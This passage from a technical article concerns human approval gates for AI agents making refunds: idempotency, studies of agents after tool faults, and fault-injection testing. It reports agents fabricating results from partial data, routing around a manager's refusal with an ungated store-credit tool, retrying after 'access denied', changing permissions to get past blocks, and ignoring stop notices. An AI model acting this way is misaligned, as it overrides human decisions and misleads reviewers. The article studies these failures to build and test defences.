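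Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem without a known limit on how long a payment can stay in progress. The proof compares two cases:

1. The first payment never happens. To complete the refund, the scaffold must eventually pay again, say within an hour.
2. The first payment is slow and goes through after two hours. Until then, every check gives the same result as in the first case, so the scaffold again pays within the hour. The customer receives two refunds.

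However long the scaffold waits before paying again, the first payment could take longer, unless the provider guarantees a limit. If the provider promises that every payment succeeds or fails within ten minutes, and that its list is never more than two minutes out of date, the scaffold can wait twelve minutes, check the list and then safely decide whether to pay again. According to Li, few services document such a limit.

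Li also ran agents against simulated services and injected faults such as lost replies and slow requests. Adding automatic retries that the agent could not see reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%.

### A reviewer who is slower than the timeout

Retries can create duplicate approval requests even when every component works. Suppose the refund tool calls an approval service and waits for the answer. The manager needs six minutes to read the complaint, but the scaffold times out each call after 60 seconds, and the retry creates a new request.

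With up to three retries, the scaffold sends requests at zero, one, two and three minutes and stops at four minutes. When the manager finishes reading, the screen shows four identical requests, and no call is waiting for any of them. If only a waiting call can make the payment, the customer gets nothing. If each approval triggers a payment without a waiting call and the manager approves all four, the customer gets $16,000. Without a limit on retries, the scaffold would have created six requests by the time the manager was ready to answer.

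By default, LangGraph's retry policy reruns a node that times out, so a node that waits for a person in this way is exposed to the problem. Pausing with `interrupt()` avoids it, because the node isn't running while the manager decides.

The four payments satisfy the gate's second guarantee because each request had its own approval, and each approval led to one execution. The guarantee limits payments per approval, so it prevents the shop from paying the same refund twice only if every attempt at that refund shares one request.

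### Making a retry harmless

The shop can start by giving each intended refund a request identifier that stays the same on every retry. It can build the identifier from information that exists before the first attempt, such as the complaint number and the item. The database then accepts only one request per identifier. In the six-minute example, each retry finds the open request and waits for its answer, so the manager sees one request instead of four.

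The identifier must not come from code that produces a new value on each run. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* gives this warning about random keys for payments. When a workflow restarts from its saved history, a key keeps its value only if it was created inside a saved step. The Spark bug is a reason to give each attempt its own number as well. Progress reports should include that number, but the manager's decision should be attached to the request that all the attempts share.

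Even with a stable identifier, the second attempt can propose a different amount, such as $4,400, so the shop also has to bind each approval to its exact arguments. The payment function already enforces this if it compares each payment with the stored approval. The scaffold should write amounts in one standard form, or the comparison may treat "4000" and "4000.00" as different and hold a valid refund.

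Two attempts with identical arguments would both pass that comparison, so each approval must also be single-use. The payment function can check the arguments and claim the approval in one database operation:

```
UPDATE requests
SET status = 'executing'
WHERE id = 81
  AND status = 'approved'
  AND tool = 'refund'
  AND customer = 5520
  AND amount = 4000;
```

If two servers resume the same run, both send this update, but only one changes a row, and only that server may pay. The database can't protect the shop from a crash just afterwards, because the status will be "executing" whether the scaffold crashed before it contacted the provider or after the money left.

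AWS offers developers two ways to handle an interrupted workflow step. By default, the workflow runs the step again, which could repeat a payment. The alternative records that the step has started, waits for confirmation of that record, and then runs the code. If the step is interrupted, the workflow reports an error instead of rerunning it. A retry policy could still rerun the step, so AWS's card-payment example also turns retries off.

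AWS states that this combination runs the step "exactly once", but it guarantees only that the step runs at most once. If the crash comes after the workflow records the start but before the payment, the customer receives nothing until someone investigates.

The shop can retry safely after such a crash only if the payment provider recognises repeated requests. Liu and colleagues make the same point about CapLease, which ties authorisations to saved state but still needs a service that can handle repeated requests. The provider can recognise a repeat by its idempotency key, such as "refund-81", which the scaffold attaches to the payment. The provider makes the payment the first time it receives the key. If the key arrives again, the provider returns the original result without paying again.

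The scaffold can now resend the payment until it gets a reply, and the average number of payments in the lost-reply example falls from 1.0204 to exactly one. Li proves that this also works when the first payment is slow or the network delivers one message twice. The shop can't prevent the duplicate delivery by checking first, because both copies come from a single attempt.

In Li's experiments, letting agents attach a key to every operation that changes something reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents left the key off the first attempt or changed it on a retry, so it is better for the scaffold to attach the key than to rely on the model. When keys were available for all these operations and software attached them, 99% of tasks finished exactly once. Under the services' original rules, only 87% did, even with a recovery method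 that could see requests still in progress.

An idempotency key protects the shop only under certain conditions:

- The scaffold must save the key before it sends the payment. LangChain describes a node that generates a key, pays and crashes before finishing. The key is lost, so the retry generates a new one and can pay again.
- The provider must still remember the key. If it keeps keys for 24 hours, and the scaffold crashes on Friday evening and restarts on Monday morning, a repeated payment looks new. The shop then needs proof that the first payment ended without effect before it tries again.
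- Every payment must go through the same provider with the same key. If the shop switches to a backup provider during an outage, or an employee issues the refund by hand, neither provider may be able to detect the duplicate.

The scaffold also has to interpret the provider's reply correctly. Some services return an error when a key is repeated. According to AWS, this error usually means the first attempt succeeded. If the code records it as a failed refund, the agent may propose another one. If no reply arrives, the outcome is unknown, and the shop should check the payment's status with the provider before closing the request.

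Idempotency keys don't protect against retries of a refused refund, because the refund request never reaches the provider. So the gate has to store the refusal as a final state under the same stable identifier. Once the status changes from "pending" to "refused", no update can change it back. Every retry and resumed run reads the status before it requests the manager's approval or issues the refund. If a queue restarts a job by mistake, as in Hive, the job would then find the refusal and stop. The gate should also return the refusal as an ordinary result, so that a retry policy can't treat it as an error. A bad refund then has one 2% chance of being wrongly approved instead of ten.

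New evidence may justify a second request for the same refund. That request needs its own identifier, such as the old one with a number added. But if the agent can increase that number itself, it can keep submitting requests until someone approves one, and the gate will accept each request as valid. The shop can show the manager all earlier refusals for the order and require an employee to open any request after the second.

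## How agents behave after a tool fails

When a tool fails, an agent's scaffold usually passes the error to the language model as the result of the tool call, and the model chooses what to do next. It may repeat the call, try another tool, report the problem or carry on as if nothing had happened. An ordinary program would instead follow an error handler that a developer wrote in advance.

The reviewer at an approval gate may therefore see a request based on faulty data. Suppose the shop sent the customer a replacement espresso machine last week, but the shipping lookup fails and returns an empty list. The model writes "no replacement sent" in the approval request, and the finance manager approves the $4,000 refund, so the customer gets both a new machine and the money. The gate has still met all four guarantees, because the manager approved exactly this payment and the scaffold made it once.

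The agent may also treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. If the manager refuses the refund and the model receives only "permission denied", it may act as if the refund tool were broken and look for another way to compensate the customer, such as a store-credit tool that the shop never put behind the approval gate.

### Four studies of agents with faulty tools

Four studies injected faults into agents' tools and recorded what the agents did. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared the agents' answers with known correct ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) measured how far task scores fell under a mix of faults taken from real bug reports. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) examined whether agents noticed a fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) introduced a tool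 for replaying a fault on a developer's own agent and tried it on five agent configurations.

| Study | Models | Size | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 tasks, 2,100 runs with a fault | Nine types |
| Iannillo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B | 25 tasks, 1,350 runs, 450 of them with fault injection | Six types |
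| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a reasoning and a standard version | 24 tasks, 1,920 trials | Four types |
| Mazumder and Lia | Gemini 2.5 Flash in two set-ups, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini | 120 scenarios per configuration | Twelve types, four of them attacks |

None of the four studies measured an approval gate, and Iannillo and colleagues state that they excluded workflows with a human in the loop, so applying these results to gates is an inference. The studies also did not test any of the largest current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the exact rates may differ for those models.

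### Wrong answers built on partial data

Kaynar and colleagues gave their agents eight tools, including file access, a database, a local web server and a command line. Most of the tools were real rather than simulated, so an agent that tried to read a forbidden file got a genuine operating system error. Each task had a known answer that the agent could reach another way if the usual tool failed. Timeouts, network errors and database locks were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six fault types persisted however often the agent retried.

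The researchers sorted the final answers into three groups. Correct answers matched the known result, fabricated answers stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and in honest failures the agent said the data was unavailable or gave no result.

The smaller Llama model answered correctly in 19% of runs and DeepSeek-V4 in 68%. Fabrication rates ranged from 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the smaller Llama. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19%). The table shows the results by fault type, averaged over the four models.

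| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
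| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data led agents to fabricate far more often than any other fault did. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total revenue "across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750.

Most fabrication began when the agent first accepted partial or malformed data from a tool, not after many failed retries. After receiving such data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion".

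In another experiment, the task and the faulty call stayed the same and only the tool's response changed. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16% with an explicit denial. The response made little difference for the smaller Llama model, which fabricated in 33% of runs even after a denial.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the table. The table covers only runs with a fault, so some of its wrong answers may be mistakes the agents would have made anyway. But the 38.3% may be too low for truly partial data, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the result had only one row to begin with.

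Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more for fabrication than the model does. In their analysis, fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variance and the model for 3.8%, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

### Faults that carry no error message

A tool that returns partial data reports success, so the model has to detect the problem from the content alone. Kraishan measured how much harder this is than detecting a fault that produces an error message. Each faulty trial contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a corrupted value. The first three produced an error message. The corrupted value had the right type but the wrong content, such as a number changed by 20 to 60%. A separate model then judged from the agent's text whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge's input did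 not indicate whether Kraishan had injected a fault.

The agents noticed 91.3% of the faults that came with an error message and 58.8% of the corrupted values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded, so they probably flagged some of the corrupted values by chance. Detection rates for the three faults with error messages were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the message itself.

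The corrupted values had little effect on what the agents did. In 60.4% of those trials, the agent left the simulated environment in the same state as in a fault-free run, and even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Kraishan explains that a wrong value the agent only reads changes what it reports rather than what it does. Such errors still matter for an approval gate, because the manager acts on what the agent reports in the approval request.

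Mazumder and Lia found a similar gap. By their published counts, the five configurations together passed 184 of 200 scenarios with timeouts, server errors, permission errors or renamed fields, but only 95 of 200 with outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. In one scenario, the task was to find India's current population, and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Three configurations presented that figure as current, although the tool's response included the year.

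Empty results were especially hard for Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini, which each passed one scenario in ten. To pass, an agent had to treat the empty result as missing information rather than as proof that nothing existed. The model in the shipping example failed to make this distinction.

The two studies scored agents by different rules, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Kraishan counted an agent as successful if it mentioned a problem, while AgentCheck had a specific pass rule for each fault. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Still, the gap is in the same direction in both studies, across different models and tasks.

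A third study, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions whose answers the tool never supplied. With a typical business prompt, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". For truncated data, the figure was only 3.5%, compared with 38.3% in Kaynar and colleagues' study, probably because the data stopped in a different place. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. A shortened list of sales can still be added up, and nothing in it shows that rows are missing.

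Some models answer anyway when a tool clearly reports that it found nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested models with a search tool that reported finding no reliable results. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 then declined to answer 84% of the unanswerable questions on average, up from 24% when the tool returned irrelevant passages. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the share rose only from 1% to 3%, because they often answered from memory. Those two models were right on 39% of the questions without any supporting passage. A support agent might recall a plausible returns policy in the same way, and the manager could not tell from the request that no document supported it.

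### Catching bad data before the reviewer sees it

Kaynar and colleagues tested a monitor that used a second, stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error had appeared, this model reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. Before the monitor accepted a final answer, ordinary code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool's output and recalculated simple totals and averages. The second model then checked only whether the answer addressed the original question. An earlier version, which just asked the model whether the answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

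The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared. The code checks alone didn't help with partial data (40.7% fabrication), because a total calculated from half the rows is correct for those rows.

A gate that checks whether each figure in a request appears in a tool's output would have the same weakness. In the shipping example, "no replacement sent" matches the empty list.

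Prompt instructions had mixed results. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value, the overall fabrication rate fell to 13.7%, but the rate after partial data stayed at about 40%. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, but detection did not measurably improve.

Sethi and colleagues got a much larger effect by requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" as the retrieval status before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An approval request could include the same field for each lookup. But in their test, the tool never returned a usable answer, so the result doesn't show that a model would write "FAILED" after receiving a plausible but incomplete list.

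The evidence on reasoning also conflicts. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In Kraishan's trials, reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than standard models from the same family. The reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but there was no clear difference in how often they recovered. These results may both be right, because Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same models, while Kraishan compared different versions. Neither result justifies relying on a reasoning model to catch bad data in an approval request.

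The shop can make the manager less reliant on the model's summary by having the scaffold look up the decisive facts itself and show them beside the summary. For a refund, these would include earlier refunds and replacement shipments. The scaffold can compare the number of records it received with a separate count from the database, and mark the list as incomplete if they differ. The manager would see "shipping records: incomplete" next to the model's claim that the shop sent no replacement. The scaffold can also list every tool call that failed during the run. But if it only repeats the model's faulty query, it may get the same empty list.

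### Model size and framework

Iannillo and colleagues tested whether larger models help agents cope with faults in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source projects and used GPT-4o to classify them. Of these, 13,824 described a failure whose type and duration the researchers could use. Explicit errors made up 71% of these failures, wrong content with no error 19%, and delayed or missing responses 10%. Of the same failures, 91% were permanent, meaning that they recurred until someone fixed them.

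The researchers then injected faults drawn from this mix while agents worked on 25 tasks. They ran each task three times for every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. Agents called their tools directly in the first condition, through the fault injector without any faults in the second, and through the injector with faults in the third. With faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

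Much of that fall was unavoidable, because no agent can finish a task that depends on a tool that never works. The scoring also penalised honest reports of failure. One agent said it could not use a map search and offered to try another approach, and it scored zero on every measure. At an approval gate, that response would often be the right one. The fall therefore shows how much useful work the faults prevented, but not how often agents did something harmful. Iannillo and colleagues also describe their mix of faults as a stress test, because people report lasting failures on GitHub more often than brief ones.

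The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter model. The estimated difference was -0.009 (95% confidence interval -0.39 to 0.37), so a moderate benefit or harm from size remains possible. With faults, the larger model finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller one 95.6%, a difference that could also be due to chance. Both models come from one family, so the results provide little evidence about model size in general.

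The evidence that the framework matters more is weaker. Agents built with LangChain lost the least. The planning agent from the benchmark MCP-Bench lost 0.93 points more than they did, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.86, and OpenAI's Agents SDK lost 0.84 more, with an interval that includes zero. The MCP-Bench agent also made more tool calls, so it met 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers call the framework effect suggestive and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

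The frameworks differed more clearly in how often their agents switched to a different tool after a faulty call. The MCP-Bench agent did so 68% of the time, compared with 33% for each of the other two. If agents react to refusals as they do to faulty calls, a framework that plans a new set of tool calls each round could make an agent more likely to try to issue store credit after a refund is refused.

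### When a refusal looks like a broken tool

Some agents in the study by Iannillo and colleagues kept trying after repeated "access denied" errors. One agent wrote, "Since previous attempts denied access, maybe still can try?" It considered stopping but continued until it ran out of turns. In the reasoning records the researchers examined, no agent determined whether a failure was temporary or permanent.

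In that experiment the denials were faults, so retrying was at worst a waste of time. Sometimes an agent can also change the file permissions that blocked it. Kaynar and colleagues normally prevented this. When they allowed it for the 24 tasks with a permission error, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The smaller Llama model's share rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

If someone set a file's permissions wrongly during an update, an agent that corrects them saves an employee the work. But the same behaviour is wrong if the shop's manager set the restriction on purpose. An error such as "permission denied" can appear in both situations, and a benchmark that scores only completed tasks rewards the agent for getting past either one. A gate must therefore distinguish a broken permission, which someone should repair, from a deliberate refusal, which the agent should accept.

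In AgentCheck, the Llama agent passed three of ten permission-error scenarios, then all ten after Mazumder and Lia added automatic retries. The retries probably worked because the injected error affected only one call. After a manager's refusal, the same retries could cause trouble because they would just ask the manager again.

The wording of an error message strongly affects what agents do. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. In one set of tasks, a service rejected a call until the agent logged in again. The agents completed none of these tasks when the message gave only the cause, 28% when it added "Please re-authorize to continue", and 53% when it named the login tool. If a refusal comes with a standard suggestion to log in again, an agent could therefore try to fix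 a login problem that doesn't exist.

A vague message can instead lead an agent to repeat a rejected call. In another set of tasks, a service rejected a call because of a request limit, and repeating the call would have succeeded. When the message read only "Operation failed", the agents completed 59% of the tasks, so they must have repeated the call in at least that many. When the message mentioned the limit, they completed 5%. If a gate reports a refusal as "Operation failed", the agent may well submit the refund again.

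*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of a gate, although it tested an automated policy check rather than human approval and injected no faults. Five Qwen models worked on customer-service tasks while the check blocked any call that broke the rules. The check blocked 983 calls when the models were told only that a call had not run, and 719 when they were also told which rule it broke and given a hint. Many of those denials invited a corrected attempt, for example after the customer had confirmed an exchange. A manager's refusal usually doesn't, so a human approval gate has to indicate whether the agent may try again.

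An agent can also make the opposite mistake and describe a fault as a refusal. With a neutral prompt, the model that Sethi and colleagues tested attributed about 12 of 688 tool failures to a policy or restriction that did not exist. The shop's agent could tell a customer that the manager had refused a refund when the approval service was actually down.

The gate can reduce both mistakes by returning a separate result for each situation, as in this example:

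| Situation | Result the model receives | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| The manager refused | Refused; final for this refund | The agent informs the customer and makes no further attempt |
| The manager has not answered | Pending | The run stays paused |
| The approval service is down | No decision; service unavailable | The scaffold holds the refund and alerts an operator |
| The manager approved, but the payment account lacks access | Approved; payment account needs repair | An operator restores access |

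The agent's account should not be able to change the gate's settings or the payment account's permissions. If the shop wants an agent to repair other permissions, it can require approval for each repair, so that a person decides whether the restriction was a mistake.

Clear tool results make a wrong reaction less likely, but the model can still ignore them. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, placed a stop notice in a command's output. Two older OpenAI models ignored it in all 20 trials, while a stop enforced by the scaffold worked in all 120. The shop therefore has to enforce a refusal in every tool that could have the same effect as the refused action. If the manager refuses to compensate a customer, the refund, store-credit and replacement tools should check for that refusal before they run.

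## Testing a gate with injected faults

A developer can read the refund gate's code and still not know what it does when the database rejects a write or the payment provider's reply never arrives. Fault injection tests this directly by causing a fault on purpose and observing how the system responds. Testing a gate this way requires a list of faults, a way to cause each one at a chosen step, and a rule for deciding whether the result was correct.

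### Why ordinary tests miss these defects

Unit tests rarely trigger retries because the faults that cause them rarely happen on a developer's computer. Stoica and colleagues ran all the unit tests of eight large Java systems. Close to 10% of the tests reached code that could retry a task, but almost none of them caused a retry, because nothing failed while they ran. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests injected a temporary error, and most of those checked little more than whether the right handler caught it.

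About 10% of the tests that reached retry code limited retries to zero, one or two attempts, presumably to keep the tests fast. For 42 of the 70 retry bugs in the study, developers added a proper test only when they fixed the bug.

*Exceptional Behaviors* (2026) ran the tests of 25 Python systems and counted 1.4 million exceptions in 17.9 million function calls. That total includes every kind of exception, so it doesn't show whether any test made a database fail while an approval was pending.

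Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurement for agents in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, which examined the test suites of ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and the coding agent OpenHands. They sampled 700 conditions in scaffold code that depends on the model's output, and checked whether the tests produced every possible outcome of each condition. The tests did so for 15 of 30 conditions that enforce a policy, but for only nine of 51 that handle recovery from errors.

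Policy checks may be better tested because they are easy to replace with a stand-in. A test can have the stand-in return "allowed" and then "refused", and confirm that the agent obeys. This test is useful, but the stand-in never crashes, hangs or returns an empty answer, so the test can't show what the agent does when the real check fails.

### How Wasabi reuses existing tests

Stoica and colleagues built Wasabi to get more out of the tests that developers already have. Its fault-injection part works in four steps.

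1. Find the places that retry. A code-analysis program called CodeQL searches for loops that can start again after an error and that contain a name with "retry" in it. GPT-4 reads each source file as well, because retries that use a queue or a state machine have no loop to search for. Together they found 323 places in eight systems. GPT-4 missed 100 of the loops, mostly in very long files.

2. Plan the tests. Wasabi runs the whole test suite once to record which tests reach which places. It then pairs each place with one test, so that it doesn't test the same retry hundreds of times. For HBase, this reduced the number of runs from 4,248 to 158. Across the eight systems, planning cut the number by a factor of between 27 and 170.

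3. Inject the fault. Just before the program calls the function that it might have to retry, Wasabi throws an exception of a kind that should trigger the retry. It runs each test once with a single exception and once with up to 100 in a row.

4. Judge the result. Wasabi applies three test oracles, which are rules for deciding whether the observed behaviour was correct. The first reports a missing limit if the program hits all 100 exceptions or keeps going for more than 15 minutes. The second reports a missing delay if the program does not pause between attempts. The third reports a possible bug if the test crashes with a different exception from the one Wasabi injected.

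The third oracle is useful because a program that gives up after a few attempts and passes on the original error is usually behaving correctly. About 90% of the crashes in Wasabi's tests were of this kind, and without the oracle a developer would have to sort through all of them.

The single exception and the series of 100 reveal different bugs. After one exception, the next attempt succeeds and the program continues, so the test shows whether the failed attempt left something broken. In HDFS, Wasabi injected one network error early in a function that reads files. The handler then caused a second, unrelated crash by trying to log details of an object the program had not created yet. Single exceptions exposed five bugs. The series of 100 outlasts any reasonable number of attempts, so it tests the retry limit and the delay between attempts. It exposed 37 bugs. But the program may never get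 past the retry in that run, so the series can't replace the single exception.

Wasabi also looks for retry bugs without running the program. It uses GPT-4 to answer questions about each file, such as whether the code waits before retrying, and CodeQL to look for exceptions that a system retries in most places but not all.

| Method | Reports | True bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | 63 | 42 |
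| GPT-4 reading the code | 139 | 79 |
| CodeQL comparing how exceptions are treated | 9 | 8 |
| Total without duplicates | 191 | 109 |

About two in three fault-injection reports were therefore correct. Some of the false alarms described the code accurately, but the behavior they reported was harmless. For example, HDFS did not pause between attempts to fetch part of a file, but it didn't need to because each attempt went to a different machine.

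The fault-injection part has two limits that matter for an approval gate. It depends on the existing tests, which reached only 135 of the 323 places. It also can't determine whether a program should have retried after an error at all, so it would miss a program that treats the manager's refusal as a temporary error and requests approval again. The shop has to specify in the test what should happen after a refusal.

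A third limit is where Wasabi throws the exception. Because it does so before the function runs, the action has never happened when the program retries. The shop needs to test the opposite case too, in which the money leaves and only the reply gets lost. Both can be simulated in a few lines:

```
1   def timeout_before_payment(refund):
2       raise TimeoutError
3
4   def timeout_after_payment(refund):
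5       provider.pay(refund)
6       raise TimeoutError
```

The scaffold receives the same error from both functions. If it then sends a new payment, the customer gets $4,000 in the first case and $8,000 in the second. A test suite with only the first function will never show the double payment.

### A test plan for the refund gate

The shop's gate is small enough to test systematically. The plan combines the eight steps of the refund with six faults:

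- an exception
- no reply, with nothing done
- a reply lost after the action took effect
- a crash followed by a restart
- a message delivered twice
- malformed data

Each fault occurs either once or repeatedly. A repeated fault lasts longer than any retry limit and ends when the test removes it. The reviewer approves, refuses or never answers. This gives

8 steps × 6 faults × 2 durations × 3 reviewer outcomes = 288 cases.

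At five seconds per case, the whole plan takes 24 minutes. To run that fast, the test has to replace the slow parts. A program stands in for the manager, a simulated clock skips the seven days, and a test version of the payment service moves no real money.

Most of these tests also don't need a live language model. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) recorded 96 responses from two models and replayed them in thousands of fault trials. Replaying a recorded tool call for the $4,000 refund keeps the call identical in every run and avoids paying for a new model response each time. The shop still needs separate tests of how a live model responds to a refusal or an outage.

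These six cases use each fault once:

| Step | Fault | Duration | Reviewer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Create the request | Exception: the list of gated actions fails to load | Repeated | Approves once asked | No payment while the list is missing, then one request and one payment |
| 3. Notify the reviewer | No reply from the mail server | Repeated | Never answers | No payment; an alert to an operator; status "expired" |
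| 4. Wait | Crash and restart | Once | Refuses | No payment; status "refused"; no second request |
| 5. Receive the decision | Malformed data: the refusal arrives as the text "false" | Once | Refuses | No payment; still pending until a valid answer arrives, then "refused" |
| 6. Resume the run | Duplicate message: two servers resume the run | Once | Approves | One payment; status "executed" |
| 7. Execute the action | Reply lost after the payment | Once | Approves | One payment; status "executed", with the confirmation number |

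Developers should write down the expected results before they run the tests. Otherwise they may be tempted to justify whatever the gate did.

Some of the 288 combinations can't occur:

- The gate should never reach step 7 after a refusal or without an answer, which removes 24 cases.
- Without an answer, there is no decision to receive in step 5, which removes 12.
- While the gate waits in step 4, it sends nothing. There is no reply to lose and no message to duplicate, and a missing reply is the same as a reviewer who never answers. This removes 18.
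- Step 1 changes nothing outside the scaffold, so no reply can get lost after an effect. This removes six.

That leaves 228 cases, or 19 minutes. Xu likewise allowed each of ten faults only at the points where it could happen. Impossible cases would pass without testing anything and make the results look better than they are. If a fault planned for step 7 fires after a refusal, the gate has already failed, because it tried to pay.

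Even a possible fault may not occur in a particular run, for instance because the scaffold took its data from a cache and never called the service. In Xu's first round of trials on each of two computers, 500 runs were meant to lose or delay a reply, but Xu could not confirm from the records that this had happened. Xu classified all 500 as unknown and ran a new set in which the injector recorded each fault. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of test, exposes an agent to a fault only in tasks that the agent has first solved without one, and its main analysis includes only runs in which the fault was triggered. The shop should therefore first run the refund once without faults, and count a case as passed only if the injector's log shows that the fault fired.

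The shop could extend the plan by adding a fourth reviewer outcome, an approval that arrives after the deadline, which would raise the total from 288 to 384. Injecting faults at two different steps would give 12,096 combinations before removing the impossible ones. Running all of them would take nearly 17 hours, and testing three faults would take nearly 17 days.

### Judging a case by the payment service's record

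Each test case needs an oracle, and the four guarantees from the start provide most of it. The record to trust is the payment service's, because it shows what actually happened to the money. The model's output may describe a refund that never happened, and the gate's own database may be wrong because of the injected fault. Xu followed the same principle by giving the simulated service that carried out the actions its own database, separate from the one in which the agent's scaffold recorded its progress.

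In the shop's test, three records are available: the payments that the test service received, the answers that the simulated manager gave, and the statuses in the gate's database. If each case starts with empty records and concerns a single refund, the oracle can be short:

```
1   payments = provider.all_payments()
2   for p in payments:
3       assert manager.approved(p.customer, p.amount, before=p.time)
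4   assert len(payments) <= 1
5   if manager.refused or manager.never_answered:
6       assert len(payments) == 0
7   assert gate.status in ["executed", "refused", "expired", "abandoned"]
8   assert (gate.status == "executed") == (len(payments) == 1)
9   assert manager.number_of_requests <= 1
10  if manager.approved_in_time and fault.happened_once:
11      assert len(payments) == 1
```

An `assert` line makes the test fail if its condition is false. Lines 2 and 3 check the first guarantee, that the manager approved this customer and this amount before the money left. Line 4 checks the second. Lines 5 and 6 check the third, and line 7 checks the fourth, that the request reached a recorded end. Line 8 fails the test if the gate's record contradicts the payment service's, for example if the gate stored "abandoned" although the customer has the money.

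Lines 4 and 9 are stricter than the guarantees. The guarantees would allow a second payment if the manager approved a duplicate request, but the case contains only one intended refund. Lines 10 and 11 catch a gate that refuses everything, which would pass all the other checks. If a fault happens once and the manager approves in time, the customer should get the money.

A repeated fault affects when the test can run each check. For example, if the database rejects every write, the gate can't record any end, and failing the gate for that would be unfair. The test can check lines 2 to 6 while the fault lasts, then remove the fault, let the deadline pass on the simulated clock, and check everything.

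Xu's results show how much it matters to check more than one thing. The experiments compared a full agent scaffold with simpler versions and versions missing one part. The actions were adding an alert, updating a ticket and moving a case to its next stage. Each figure below is for one of the two computers.

- When the authorisation was invalid, the version that failed open carried out the action in all 100 trials. Every version that failed closed carried out none, and the simplest of these was no slower than the one that failed open.
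- When a reply was lost or delayed, each simpler version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version in none. In the other 34 trials, the action was a change of stage, and the service rejected the second attempt because the case had already moved on.
- A version without the code that checks the service after a fault never repeated an action. But in all 100 trials on one computer, and all 99 that produced a result on the other, it could not tell whether the action had happened.
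- When the full version could not save its evidence of an action, it left the outcome unresolved in 75 of 100 trials.

The scaffolds in the last two items would have passed a test that only counted duplicates. In the shop, their failures would correspond to refunds stuck at "executing", which line 7 catches.

These trials are the closest published precedent for a gate test, but Xu wrote the scaffold, the simulated service and the faults. The trials also reuse only 24 constructed cases, so a result of 100 out of 100 does not mean 100 independent confirmations. None of the ten faults was a lost approval request, so the shop's first five steps remain largely untested.

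### Why task success is the wrong oracle

Most tests of agents check whether the agent completed its task, which can reward the wrong behaviour at a gate. If the task is to refund the customer, an agent that pays without approval passes, while one that accepts the manager's refusal fails.

Checking the final state of a database instead of the agent's report helps, but it can still miss a repeated action. In Xu's trials, updating the same ticket twice left the same content as updating it once, and only the service's operation log showed the repetition. The shop's order page might show "refunded" after one payment or four.

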